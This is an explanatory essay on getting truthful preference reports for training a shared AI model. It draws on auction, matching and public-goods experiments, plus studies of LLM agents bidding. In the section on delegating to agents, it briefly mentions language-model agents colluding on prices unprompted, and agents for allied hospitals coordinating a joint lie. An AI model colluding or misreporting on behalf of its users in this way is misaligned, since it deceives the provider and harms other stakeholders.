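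Suppose that if East reports honestly, it has a one in ten chance of getting Permissive and otherwise gets Balanced. If it understates the value of Permissive, it is certain to get Balanced. It pays nothing either way. Permissive is worth 15 more to East than Balanced, so the chance of getting it is worth 1.5 on average. But East compares whatever it gets with each result it thought possible, weighting each by its likelihood, and feels disappointments three times as strongly as pleasant surprises. The surprises add 1.35 on average and the disappointments subtract 4.05. The chance of Permissive therefore makes East 1.2 worse off, so it prefers to lie.

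Unlike ordinary risk aversion, loss aversion can have this effect under VCG even when outcomes are certain, because the same result feels worse to someone who had hoped for more. Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment that assigned prizes to participants in a random order of priority, and found that a model with loss aversion fitted their choices better than one without it.

Participants may also doubt that the organiser will follow the rules. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 100 and 70, the seller can claim that the second bid was 95 and charge the winner 95 instead of 70, because the winner can't check. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls a mechanism credible if the organiser can't profit from breaking the rules in ways that no single participant would detect. Its results cover revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and bidders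 have independent private values from the same distribution. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible sealed-bid auction, and it isn't strategy-proof. The only auction that is both credible and strategy-proof is the rising auction.

The hospitals' provider could likewise inflate North's bill. If North expects the provider to charge as much as North's report allows, it should claim that Balanced is worth about 31, just enough to win if the others are honest. North has some reason to be suspicious. The programme that matches American medical graduates with hospitals once wrongly told applicants that honesty was best, and Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes that both errors were unintentional, but they would still have misled applicants and advertisers who trusted them.

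### Telling the explanations apart

The success of the rising clock doesn't show which explanation is right. Li proves that an organiser can run a rule in an obviously strategy-proof way exactly when it can carry out the rule using only promises that each participant could check alone. The clock therefore helps both people who can't reason through the cases and people who distrust the organiser. Showing participants the others' reports in advance wouldn't distinguish between the explanations either, because it would leave only one case to consider, remove the uncertainty that leads to disappointment, and let participants check their bills.

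More selective changes should have different effects.

| Change | Failed reasoning | Loss aversion | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the result of each report in every case | Fewer lies | Little change | Little change |
| Make a participant's favourite very likely to win | Little change | Fewer lies | Little change |
| Have a trusted auditor calculate the outcome and bills | Little change | Little change | Fewer lies |

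*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports that the first change also makes some language models bid more truthfully, though this may not hold for people.

The direction in which people misreport is also evidence about the cause. Bidders who expect the seller to inflate the second price should bid below their value, so distrust of this kind can't explain why people often bid above it in second-price auctions. Loss aversion predicts that people will understate their interest in long shots in particular.

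Zhang describes an experiment that separates some of the clock's effects. Participants submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This format is not obviously strategy-proof, and participants must still trust the organiser with their bids, but it closed about half the gap in truthful bidding between a sealed auction and a clock auction that shows rivals quitting. Zhang concludes that seeing the decision in small steps helps people recognise the best bid, but acknowledges that they may instead have learned from watching the results.

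## How people behave in strategy-proof mechanisms

Researchers can measure honesty precisely in a laboratory because they decide what each outcome is worth to each participant. In experiments since the 1980s, many people have misreported even when honesty was a dominant strategy. The share who misreport depends heavily on the form of the mechanism.

### Sealed bids and rising clocks

In 1987 Kagel, Harstad and Levin compared sealed second-price auctions with rising-clock auctions. Prices in the sealed auctions averaged 11 percent above the level that truthful bids would have produced, while prices in the clock auctions quickly settled at that level. The study used only two groups of bidders for each format, but later experiments have confirmed the result.

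Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran first-, second- and third-price auctions with five or ten bidders. In the second-price auctions, 62 percent of bids were above the bidder's value, 30 percent were within five cents of it and 8 percent were below it.

*Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that people overbid as often in later rounds as in earlier ones. But in later rounds the item went more reliably to the person who valued it most, apparently because people came to overbid by similar amounts. Suppose two bidders value an item at 50 and 45. If both bid 5 too much, the first bidder still wins, but pays 50 and makes no profit. If only the second bidder exaggerates, and bids 55, the second bidder wins despite valuing the item less. EconPort, a university handbook on experimental economics, notes that overbidding can persist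 as long as bidders still make a profit on average.

In 2015, Li repeated the comparison of sealed and clock auctions with 144 Ohio State University students in groups of four. Each student's value was the sum of an amount between $10 and $110 that was the same for the whole group and a private amount between zero and $20. Because students may already have known rising auctions, Li switched them after ten rounds to an unfamiliar version, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that amount on top of the bid.

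| Average gap between second-highest bid and second-highest value | Sealed bids | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar version, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar version, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

The average error in the standard sealed auctions was larger than the average profit the winner would have made with truthful bids, which was about $4. According to Shah and colleagues, about half of Li's sealed bids were truthful and about 40 percent were too high.

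### Which part of the clock helps

A clock auction differs from a sealed-bid one in several ways at once. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), whose results Shah and colleagues also use as a benchmark, separated these differences in an experiment with students in Berlin. They copied Li's two formats and added three intermediate ones, with 64 to 72 students in each. In two of the new formats, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. In the third, they bid live on a clock but couldn't see when their rivals quit.

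| Change to the sealed auction | Share of the total improvement after the first three rounds |
|---|---|
| A clock replays the sealed bids | About 50% |
| Students bid live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| They also see how many rivals remain | Almost 40% |

Only live bidding makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, and it had the smallest effect. In theory, seeing how many rivals remain should not matter, because a bidder with a private value learns nothing useful from it.

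In the very first round, however, students who bid live missed their true value by about €6 to €10 on average, compared with €12 to €15 for those who submitted sealed bids. The sealed bidders caught up within a round or two. Hospitals rarely choose a shared assistant, so this early advantage matters more for them than for students who play 20 rounds. But live bidding gave no such advantage when the students moved on to the unfamiliar version, so the live bidders may have done better at first because they had seen rising auctions before.

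Feedback also led some students to overbid. Students in every format started by bidding too low, but those who saw only sealed bids and results then learned to bid too high, until about 40 percent of their bids exceeded their value by more than €1. In the other formats, the share stayed below 20 percent. If a provider shows hospitals only the winning version and their bills, the hospitals might therefore report higher values with experience without becoming more accurate.

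### Shared decisions

The hospitals must all share one assistant, whereas auction bidders compete for an item that only one of them can have. The experiments closest to the hospitals' situation use the pivotal mechanism, which applies VCG payments to a yes-or-no decision about a public project.

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, found a worse failure to reveal true values than they had expected, even compared with earlier research on similar mechanisms. They couldn't explain it, and concluded that the mechanism didn't deserve further practical consideration. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that participants find it hard to notice that only the truth does well in every case, because whatever the others report, some untruthful report does just as well. In both experiments, participants chose the dominant strategy less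 than half the time.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* provides some evidence for this explanation. Its participants told the truth significantly more often when honest reporting was the only equilibrium. Honest reporting is the only equilibrium of the Groves mechanism when each participant has an ideal level of something and likes other levels less the further they are from it.

Suppose two hospitals must agree on the percentage of questions that their assistant refers to a clinician. One wants 40 percent and the other 60 percent, and each hospital's loss in dollars is the square of the difference between the chosen percentage and its ideal. The provider picks the midpoint of the two reports and charges each hospital the other's loss, as calculated from the other's report.

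| First hospital's report | Level chosen | Its own loss | Its payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (truth) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 38 | 49 | 81 | 121 | 202 |
| 30 | 45 | 25 | 225 | 250 |

Every misreport changes the level and leaves the first hospital worse off, whereas most misreports in a yes-or-no decision change nothing. In a Japanese experiment that compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the pivotal mechanism, people learned to tell the truth more easily in the continuous one.

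These results give the provider a reason to train a model that responds smoothly to the reports, as the RLHF game does in theory, instead of picking from a short list of versions. But they don't show that smoothness is enough. In another experiment, where groups used VCG to choose a public good's level from a continuous range, only half of all decisions were exactly truthful. In the example above, reporting 38 costs the first hospital only 1 percent more than reporting the truth, a difference it could easily overlook.

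The size of the penalty seems to matter too. A different Japanese study looked at participants who understood what the project was worth to them but ignored the tax for changing the decision. When the researchers changed the project's cost so that ignoring the tax lost participants more money, fewer ignored it and more told the truth.

A mechanism that is not strategy-proof can also work better in practice than one that is. One experiment compared the strategy-proof pivotal mechanism with voluntary contributions, which give everyone a reason to let the others pay. With voluntary contributions, people captured a significantly larger share of the possible gains and were more likely to end up at least as well off as they started.

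### Doctors, students and ranked lists

Laboratory stakes are small, so the mistakes people make there might disappear when their careers depend on their reports. The best evidence on this comes from clearinghouses that use ranked lists to assign people to jobs or university places.

The American residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospital training programmes, is the best-known example. In the basic procedure, called deferred acceptance, each applicant first applies to the top programme on their list. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to the next programme on their lists. If a better applicant applies later, the programme can drop someone it was keeping. Acceptances become final only when the applications stop, so applying to their first choice doesn't hurt an applicant's chance at their second.

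The organisers prominently advise applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference. But Li cites a 2018 survey by Rees-Jones in which 17 percent of applicants said they had submitted an untruthful list. In a paid experiment by Rees-Jones and Skowronek that used the same algorithm, 23 percent of medical students who had recently been through the match submitted one. Applicants are highly educated and are making one of the most important decisions of their careers, so high stakes and official advice are not enough to make everyone report truthfully.

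*The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from several countries and found substantial misreporting under deferred acceptance. Misreporting was more common among people with lower cognitive ability and those who expected stronger competition.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an applicant's ranking is truthful, since they don't know what the applicant wants. Scholarships are a rare exception. Some applicants to degree programmes rank a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, which Li describes as an unambiguous mistake.

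Researchers can run the same kind of check in a laboratory with cash prizes. In another part of his experiment, Li gave students priority numbers and asked them to rank four cash prizes worth up to $1.25. Each student in turn, starting with the highest priority, received the best remaining prize on their list. The best strategy was to rank the prizes by value, but 29 percent of the lists did not, and 36 percent of the games ended with a different assignment from the one that honest lists would have produced. When students instead took turns picking from the remaining prizes, only 7 percent of games ended with a different assignment from the one that honest choices would have produced.

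Higher stakes made little difference. In 2017 Li ran the game once with each of 101 new groups, for prizes 12 times as large. Games ended in the wrong assignment 40 percent of the time with lists and 8 percent of the time with picking in turn. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first.

Some applicants might rank untruthfully to avoid disappointment, as Dreyfuss and colleagues suggested. An experiment tested this by asking participants to rank two fictitious jobs, one paying €10 and the other €4, without knowing which would be available. Ranking the better job first raised the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points in both versions of the experiment. In one version, the two jobs were about equally likely to be available. In the other, the better job was unlikely to be available, which gave people who hated disappointment a reason to rank it second. The share who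 did so was only 3.7 percentage points higher in this version, a barely significant difference. Rates of untruthful ranking in earlier laboratory experiments ranged from 14 to 75 percent, so fear of disappointment probably explains only a small part of it.

### What the mistakes cost

A count of misreports can exaggerate the damage. An applicant who is sure to get their first choice can rank the others in any order without changing their match. Someone who leaves out a programme that would never have accepted them also loses nothing. An unknown number of the 17 percent of doctors who admitted to submitting an untruthful list were therefore not harmed by it.

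Other mistakes are expensive. In Li's high-stakes game, a third of the students who submitted lists ranked the prizes wrongly, and they lost an average of $2.30 when the average prize was $7.50.

In the Berlin auctions, small errors in either direction cost little, and large overbids cost much more than large underbids. People respond to these costs even when they don't recognise the dominant strategy. Georganas and colleagues (2017) changed the losses from overbidding and found that this strongly affected bids in sealed second-price auctions. A similar change had a much smaller effect in clock auctions, where more people seem to understand what to do.

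### Explaining the rules

Li's instructions didn't mention dominant strategies or recommend a way to play, because he wanted to see what people would do on their own. A provider has no reason to withhold this advice, so laboratory error rates may overstate how often people would make mistakes in practice. But many of the doctors didn't follow the clear advice they received.

People seem more likely to report truthfully when they are shown the consequences of their reports than when they are asked to work them out. In a Japanese experiment with the pivotal mechanism, a detailed payoff table greatly increased truthful reporting, while practising the payoff calculations beforehand had almost no effect.

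A payoff table is practical for one yes-or-no decision. For the hospitals, the table would have to cover every combination of values that the other two might report for three versions, and a table for a reward model that scores thousands of responses would be too large for anyone to read. The provider could instead explain that each hospital faces a menu of prices that its own report can't change. A similar explanation works for job matching. The other applicants' lists determine which jobs you could get, and you get whichever of those you rank highest.

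It isn't clear how much it helps to describe a mechanism better. In 2023 Gonczarowski and colleagues tested different descriptions of the second-price auction. Shah and colleagues put the average error in that experiment at between 51 and 55 cents, so probably no description did much better than another.

The Berlin results suggest another way to explain the rules. After collecting the reports, the provider could replay the decision in steps and show each hospital the point at which a higher report would have started to cost it money. The replay would come too late to change the current report, so the provider would have to run practice rounds with simulated hospitals first. Harstad found in 2000 that people who had first bid in clock auctions did somewhat better when they moved to sealed bids, so some of what they learn in one format may carry over.

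### Making people state a lie

A different approach relies on people's dislike of lying. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested it on 159 participants at Texas A&M University. In each round, two participants played workers and a third played a "staffer" who wanted to know the workers' skill levels. Each worker was equally likely to be a beginner or an expert, privately knew which, and reported being one or the other.

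A beginner earned $2 if the other worker claimed to be a beginner and $4 if the other claimed to be an expert. The beginner's own claim did not affect these earnings, so telling the truth and lying were both dominant strategies. But lying raised the other worker's pay, so two beginners who both lied earned $4 each instead of $2. The staffer earned $5 if both reports were true, $3 if one was and $1 if neither was.

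For some groups, the two reports had neutral names, "Option A" and "Option B". Other groups had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". In eight of the 14 sessions, workers could also decline to answer. With this option, a beginner could lose money by lying if the other worker declined to answer.

| Share of beginners' reports that were truthful | Two options | Third option to decline |
|---|---|---|
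| Neutral labels | 20% | 27% |
| Typed statements | 65% | 51% |

With two options, typed statements more than tripled the rate of honesty. They raised the staffer's average earnings by about 90 cents, from $3.27, and reduced the two workers' combined earnings by about a dollar, from $7.52. With neutral labels, adding the third option had a small, statistically insignificant effect. Brown and colleagues point out that workers rarely declined to answer, so lying cost a beginner only 5 to 9 cents on average even when it was no longer a dominant strategy.

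This experiment is closer to East and South exaggerating to help each other than to one hospital lying for its own benefit. Honesty never directly reduced workers' own pay, so even a mild dislike of lying could be enough to change their reports. But people also give up money to be honest. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of 90 papers, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries. In that analysis, people passed up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

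A provider could easily use this finding by asking a hospital's director to sign a sentence such as "Balanced is worth $35,000 a year to us". The director would need to know whether the sentence is true. A worker knows whether the screen said "beginner", but estimating what an assistant is worth to a hospital takes a lot of judgment, and a director could choose a convenient figure without feeling dishonest. The problem is worse with a reward model, because a group can shift thousands of scores slightly without making any one statement that is plainly a lie.

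### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists sometimes reward people with a chance to win a fixed prize instead of with money. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so anyone who wants the prize should maximise their chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. This could help a provider that wants its annotators to report probabilities honestly.

Suppose an annotator reports a probability $q$ that a panel of doctors will later judge an answer safe. The annotator wins the prize with probability $1 - (1-q)^2$ if the panel judges it safe and $1 - q^2$ if it doesn't. With a true belief of $p$, the overall chance of winning is

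$$1 - p(1-p) - (q - p)^2$$

The chance of winning is highest at $q = p$. An annotator who believes the probability is 70 percent has a 79 percent chance of winning by reporting 70 percent and a 75 percent chance by reporting 50 percent.

The theory is sound, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found in 2022 that false reports can increase when people learn how such payments work. The example suggests one possible reason. A report of 50 percent gives the annotator a 75 percent chance of winning whatever the panel decides, while an honest report gives 91 percent if the answer is safe and only 51 percent if it isn't. Someone who sees these figures may prefer the fixed 75 percent, even though the honest report gives a better chance overall.

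Lottery tickets are less useful for the hospitals' choice. The provider can pay an annotator entirely in tickets, but most of what a hospital gains from an assistant is better care, which the provider can't turn into a chance of a prize.

### From students to hospitals

Participants in these experiments reported one number, one word or a short list, and they knew exactly what each outcome was worth to them. A hospital has to work out its own values before it can report them as a reward model, and the model will contain errors even if everyone involved is trying to be honest. The provider has no true values to compare the model with, so it can't tell whether an odd report is a lie, a misunderstanding of the rules or an unusual preference.

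Hospitals also get feedback much more slowly. A student in Berlin saw the results of 20 auctions in about an hour and a half, and improved most in the first few rounds. A hospital that chooses an assistant every three years would need almost a decade to see the results of four decisions, and by then the models and its staff would have changed. It would probably behave like a student in the first round, when errors were largest.

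On the other hand, hospitals can hire advisers, though general training in economics may not be enough. In Li's high-stakes game, 34 percent of students who had taken a course in game theory submitted a wrong list, compared with 33 percent of those who hadn't. Among economics students, 46 percent submitted a wrong list, compared with 31 percent of other students, though this difference could be due to chance. A consultant who studies the rules of one mechanism should do better than a student who once took a course, but might notice that East and South could gain by exaggerating together. In the experiment by Gantner and colleagues, few groups found such a strategy until they could talk about it.

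Persuading even one hospital to report honestly could change the outcome. Suppose each hospital overstates the value of its favourite version by 11 percent, the percentage by which prices exceeded the truthful level in the sealed auctions of 1987. Permissive then narrowly beats Balanced, and all three hospitals are worse off than under honest reporting. North's net benefit falls from 10 to zero, East's from 35 to about 23 and South's from 30 to 25.5. If an adviser persuades East alone to report honestly, Balanced wins again, and East's net benefit rises to about 28.

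## Evidence from AI training and from AI agents acting for people

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people submitted bids, votes or rankings, and no AI system learned from them. Stakeholders in an alignment mechanism know that their answers will shape a model they may use for years, and knowing this can change what people report even when they have no money to gain.

### Teaching a machine to be fair

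In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. All 213 participants played 24 rounds as the responding player, with partners who were supposedly either human or AI. About half learned beforehand that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session with larger stakes.

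People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did. The two groups treated fair offers alike. The participants may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones later, so in a second experiment some were told that only other people would encounter the AI. They too gave up money to make the AI fairer.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same pattern across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour when they played again, even though they knew that nobody would use their new choices for training.

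Participants gave up little money by rejecting an offer. In the first experiment of 2023, the bonus was 5 percent of what a participant earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 meant a one in 24 chance of losing 15 cents. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and a feeling of being watched may explain part of the difference. The researchers didn't ask about motives. In the WashU press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests participants may just have followed a natural urge to reject unfair offers, without thinking much about the future.

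If stakeholders do care how a model treats strangers, a mechanism that adds up values may count some people twice. Suppose 10 of the 35 that East reports for Balanced reflects its concern for North's patients. North has already included those patients in its 40. Without the extra 10, Balanced would only tie with Permissive at 95. East's report is sincere, and East has no reason under VCG to leave the 10 out.

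### Steering a recommendation algorithm

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the researchers could change what people believed about the algorithm without changing what they heard. After a warm-up session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest received no new information.

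People who had read about likes and dislikes used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. The uninformed group fell in between. The half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the other half, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each one, as if they were training the player more than enjoying the music.

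In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms. Some ignore things they like because they fear getting too much of the same, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

Listeners who ignore a song they like because they expect the algorithm to overreact are giving a false report, though those who just press a button more often are not. These listeners weren't competing with anyone for control of a shared system, but a doctor comparing two medical answers might misreport for the same reason. If she slightly prefers the more cautious answer but expects training to exaggerate every vote for caution, she may choose the other one. She could be right about the exaggeration if the training penalty is weak.

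Ratings collected under old rules may therefore be poor predictors of what people would report under new ones, so a provider that replaces ordinary RLHF with VCG payments should collect the preferences again.

### The same question on another day

A person can distort a preference only if they have one. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictitious patients should receive the only available kidney, based on facts such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. Each session included the same six pairs of patients among dozens of others, with the details rearranged to disguise the repetition.

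The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people, of whom 52 answered enough questions for the analysis. They gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people were perfectly consistent on all six.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when a statistical model of their priorities scored the two patients about equally.

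The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one type of model, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. Part of the disagreement within a person comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even models of an artificial participant who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. Even so, a reward model built from one day's answers may predict the next day's answers badly.

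This is a problem for dominant strategies, because showing that truthful reporting is dominant means comparing the true report with every other report, which requires one report to be true. Suppose East values Balanced at 35 on Monday and 20 on Thursday, and values Permissive at 50 on both days. If East reports on Monday, Balanced wins and East pays nothing. If it reports on Thursday, Permissive wins and East pays 25. That leaves East with a net benefit of 25, more than the 20 it now thinks Balanced is worth. Each report is the best one for that day's values. But the choice will affect the hospitals for years, and North gets a net benefit of 10 from Monday's decision and nothing from Thursday's.

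If both answers are noisy readings of a stable value, the provider can ask several times and average the answers. East's average of 27.5 puts Balanced ahead by 97.5 to 95. The bound that Sun and colleagues proved for noisy reward scores also applies in this case. If East has no settled view, however, the average is only a convention for choosing between the two answers. This is somewhat less worrying because people wavered mostly on close calls, where either choice suits them about equally well. But a choice that is close for one stakeholder may matter a great deal to another, as North's case shows.

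Asking the same question repeatedly won't do much to expose liars, because a group that has planned a lie can give the same answer every time, while an honest group changes its mind.

### Paying for careful answers

Stakeholders could resolve some of their uncertainty by putting more effort into working out what they want. Suppose East knows that Permissive is worth 50 to it, but Balanced is equally likely to be worth 35 or 5. If East doesn't investigate, it reports the average of 20 for Balanced, Permissive wins, and East's net benefit is 25. If it investigates, half the time it learns that Balanced is worth 35 and gets it for nothing. The other half, it gets Permissive with a net benefit of 25, as before. Its average net benefit rises to 30, so it should be willing to spend up to 5 on investigating.

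The three hospitals' average total value also rises by 5, from 95 to 100. The two gains match because, under VCG, a truthful participant's net benefit differs from the total value only by an amount it can't influence. VCG therefore gives each hospital the right incentive to study its own needs, at least when values are private.

This incentive applies to the hospital but not necessarily to the staff who do the work. A nurse who earns a flat fee for each comparison gains nothing by reading closely. Peer prediction payments could give her a reason to, but they carry the risks seen in the Halloween experiment. The hospital could check a sample of her comparisons against an expert panel's, but that is expensive and works only for questions with a right answer.

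### Language models as bidders

A hospital could instead let an AI agent report for it. An agent doesn't get bored, and it may have less trouble than a director working out that honesty is the best strategy.

Shah and colleagues compared five language models with human bidders in seven auction settings, with three copies of the same model competing in each auction. The table covers four of these settings and shows the average distance between bids and the theoretical prediction, as a percentage of the average predicted bid. In the common-value auctions, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of that value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated it, so bidders who don't allow for this tend to overpay, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

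| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |

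Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. In second-price auctions with private values, people mostly bid too much, and Claude usually did too, but 81 percent of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids and all of Gemini's were too low. A provider might use simulated bidders to guess which of two mechanisms people will find harder, but not to predict how people will misreport.

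GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory recommends in every sealed auction with private values. In the rising-clock auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of going through the individual price steps, so the researchers recorded no bids. It did much worse in the common-value auctions. Hospitals with interdependent values face a similar difficulty, and even a perfect reasoner in their position may have no dominant strategy.

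An auction can reach the correct outcome even when bidders misreport their values. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 single-item VCG auctions with each of two small Llama models. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its true value of 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and only one was truthful, but the item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. In the paper's example, the next-highest value is 65, so even a bid of 75 would win, though it could lose if the next-highest value were above 75.

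Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents negotiate over two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and their favourites differed, so the best deal gave each agent its favourite. Splitting both goods evenly would have produced 75 percent of the possible value, and agents that chatted freely and reached a deal averaged little more than that, at about 75 or 76 percent. Requiring formal offers raised the average to as much as 84 percent for the better model. Hospitals that let agents like these bargain directly could easily miss the best deal.

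### Explaining the rules to an agent

Zhu and colleagues tested ways to make agents more truthful. In their auctions, each of three bidders had a private value between $0 and $49. All four models bid too low on average in sealed second-price auctions, and all did better when the price rose on a clock.

| Average bid minus value, in dollars | Sealed bids | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
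| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and these plans may explain the low bids. The most common plan was to bid just under the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

Short explanations reduced errors. When the instructions included the fact that a bid determines whether you win and not what you pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens in each case cut it to $1.29. In a separate task, models acting as students put 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order when ranking schools. Telling them that a rejection only moves their application to the next school on the list reduced this to 0.2 percent.

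Other instructions made the bids worse. Asking models to think about what their opponents would do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling a model that it was risk-averse raised the error to $4.71, even though attitude to risk doesn't affect the best bid in this auction. A hospital that describes itself as cautious could therefore get a worse report from its agent. These auction results are only suggestive, because none was significant in a stricter test across the four models.

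Models bid better after reading the explanation about winning and paying, but their written reasoning didn't improve. None of the 600 plans they wrote after reading it repeated its point. A hospital therefore can't rely on its agent's stated reasons to judge whether a report is sound.

We can infer little about current agents from the sizes of these errors, because Zhu and colleagues chose older models that could follow the task but still made mistakes. They found that more capable models were already close to truthful. A capable agent probably does solve the problem of unseen dominant strategies in a simple strategy-proof mechanism, but none of these experiments tested the much harder task of scoring thousands of responses on a hospital's behalf.

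### Preferences that change with the prompt

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that VCG fails for language-model agents because their preferences depend on the prompt. According to Guo's theorem, there are always some prompts under which an agent gains by reporting the values it would have had under a different prompt.

The proof doesn't establish this. Guo fixes the agent's actual prompt, and therefore its values, and then looks for a profitable lie. The ordinary VCG theorem rules out such a lie in this case. Guo finds one only because the proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment, so that participants receive money for the harm they cause. Under the reversed rule, North would collect 85 for imposing Cautious on East and South, so it would gain by claiming that Cautious was worth 100 to it. Under the real rule, the same claim would make North pay 85 and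 end up 25 worse off.

The premise still raises a difficulty because an agent's "true preference" may be undefined until someone chooses a prompt. Suppose North asks its agent to weigh safety against convenience, and the agent values the three versions at 60, 40 and 0, as before. If North instead stresses that no patient may come to harm, the same agent values Cautious at 100. It then pays 85 for Cautious and gains 15 by its new values, more than the 10 it would have gained from Balanced. By the old values, it loses 25. VCG works correctly for both sets of values, but it can't determine which set is North's. East had the same problem on Monday and Thursday, but here a staff member may settle it by accident when wording the prompt.

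Guo's estimates suggest that outright reversals are uncommon. Across four older models, the estimated chance that a change of prompt reverses a preference during a game ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 percent. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. But these mechanisms don't settle which of an agent's preferences is the honest one, and Guo's upper limit on the chance of a reversal rises with the number of points at which an agent may have to choose.

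### What delegation leaves in place

Even an agent that reasons perfectly can't spend more than North's budget of 20. With that budget, no report is always best for North, although a good agent might guess the other hospitals' reports more accurately than North's staff would.

A capable agent could make some misreports more likely. In the earlier example, a risk-averse stakeholder valued a response style at 50 but did best by reporting about 39.5. A human director might report 50 without ever working that out, but an agent that understood the director's attitude to risk would find the lower number.

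Agents for allies such as East and South might also work out a profitable joint lie from the rules alone, without the chat that most groups in Innsbruck needed. Guo cites research in which language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. If East and South use the same model with similar instructions, their agents might even settle on the same exaggeration without exchanging a message. As agents improve, a provider should expect their honesty to depend more closely on whether it benefits the people they act for.

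Hospitals must also tell their agents what they want. This is easier than reporting to a provider because a hospital has little reason to deceive its own agent, but it still has to know its values and convey them. In the experiments reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people could let a language model play economic games for them after answering seven questions with two options each. Those answers can distinguish at most 128 kinds of people. By comparison, a hospital that can value each of three versions at any whole number from 0 to 60 has more than 220,000 possible reports.

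The same experiments found that in all five games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when they faced an AI instead of a human. Such resentment could matter under VCG, where East can raise North's bill at no cost to itself.

An agent could at least improve on the questions in a form. It could ask North's staff about the same choice on several days, in different words, and show them where their answers conflict. Someone at North would still have to decide which answer to keep.

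## Mechanisms without payments

If the provider charges nothing, no hospital can run out of money or buy influence. But the payments also made lying unprofitable, so the provider needs another way to keep reports honest.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only deterministic strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) contrasts this with VCG, which can treat everyone alike and still maximise total value because it uses payments and assumes quasi-linear utility.

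The Borda count, which ordinary RLHF resembles, can reward a hospital for lying about its preferences. Each hospital gives two points to its favourite version and one to its second choice. With honest rankings, Permissive wins with 4 points, ahead of Balanced with 3 and Cautious with 2. If North ranks Balanced first instead of its true favourite, Cautious, then Balanced and Permissive tie at 4. If a coin toss breaks the tie, North gets 20 on average instead of nothing.

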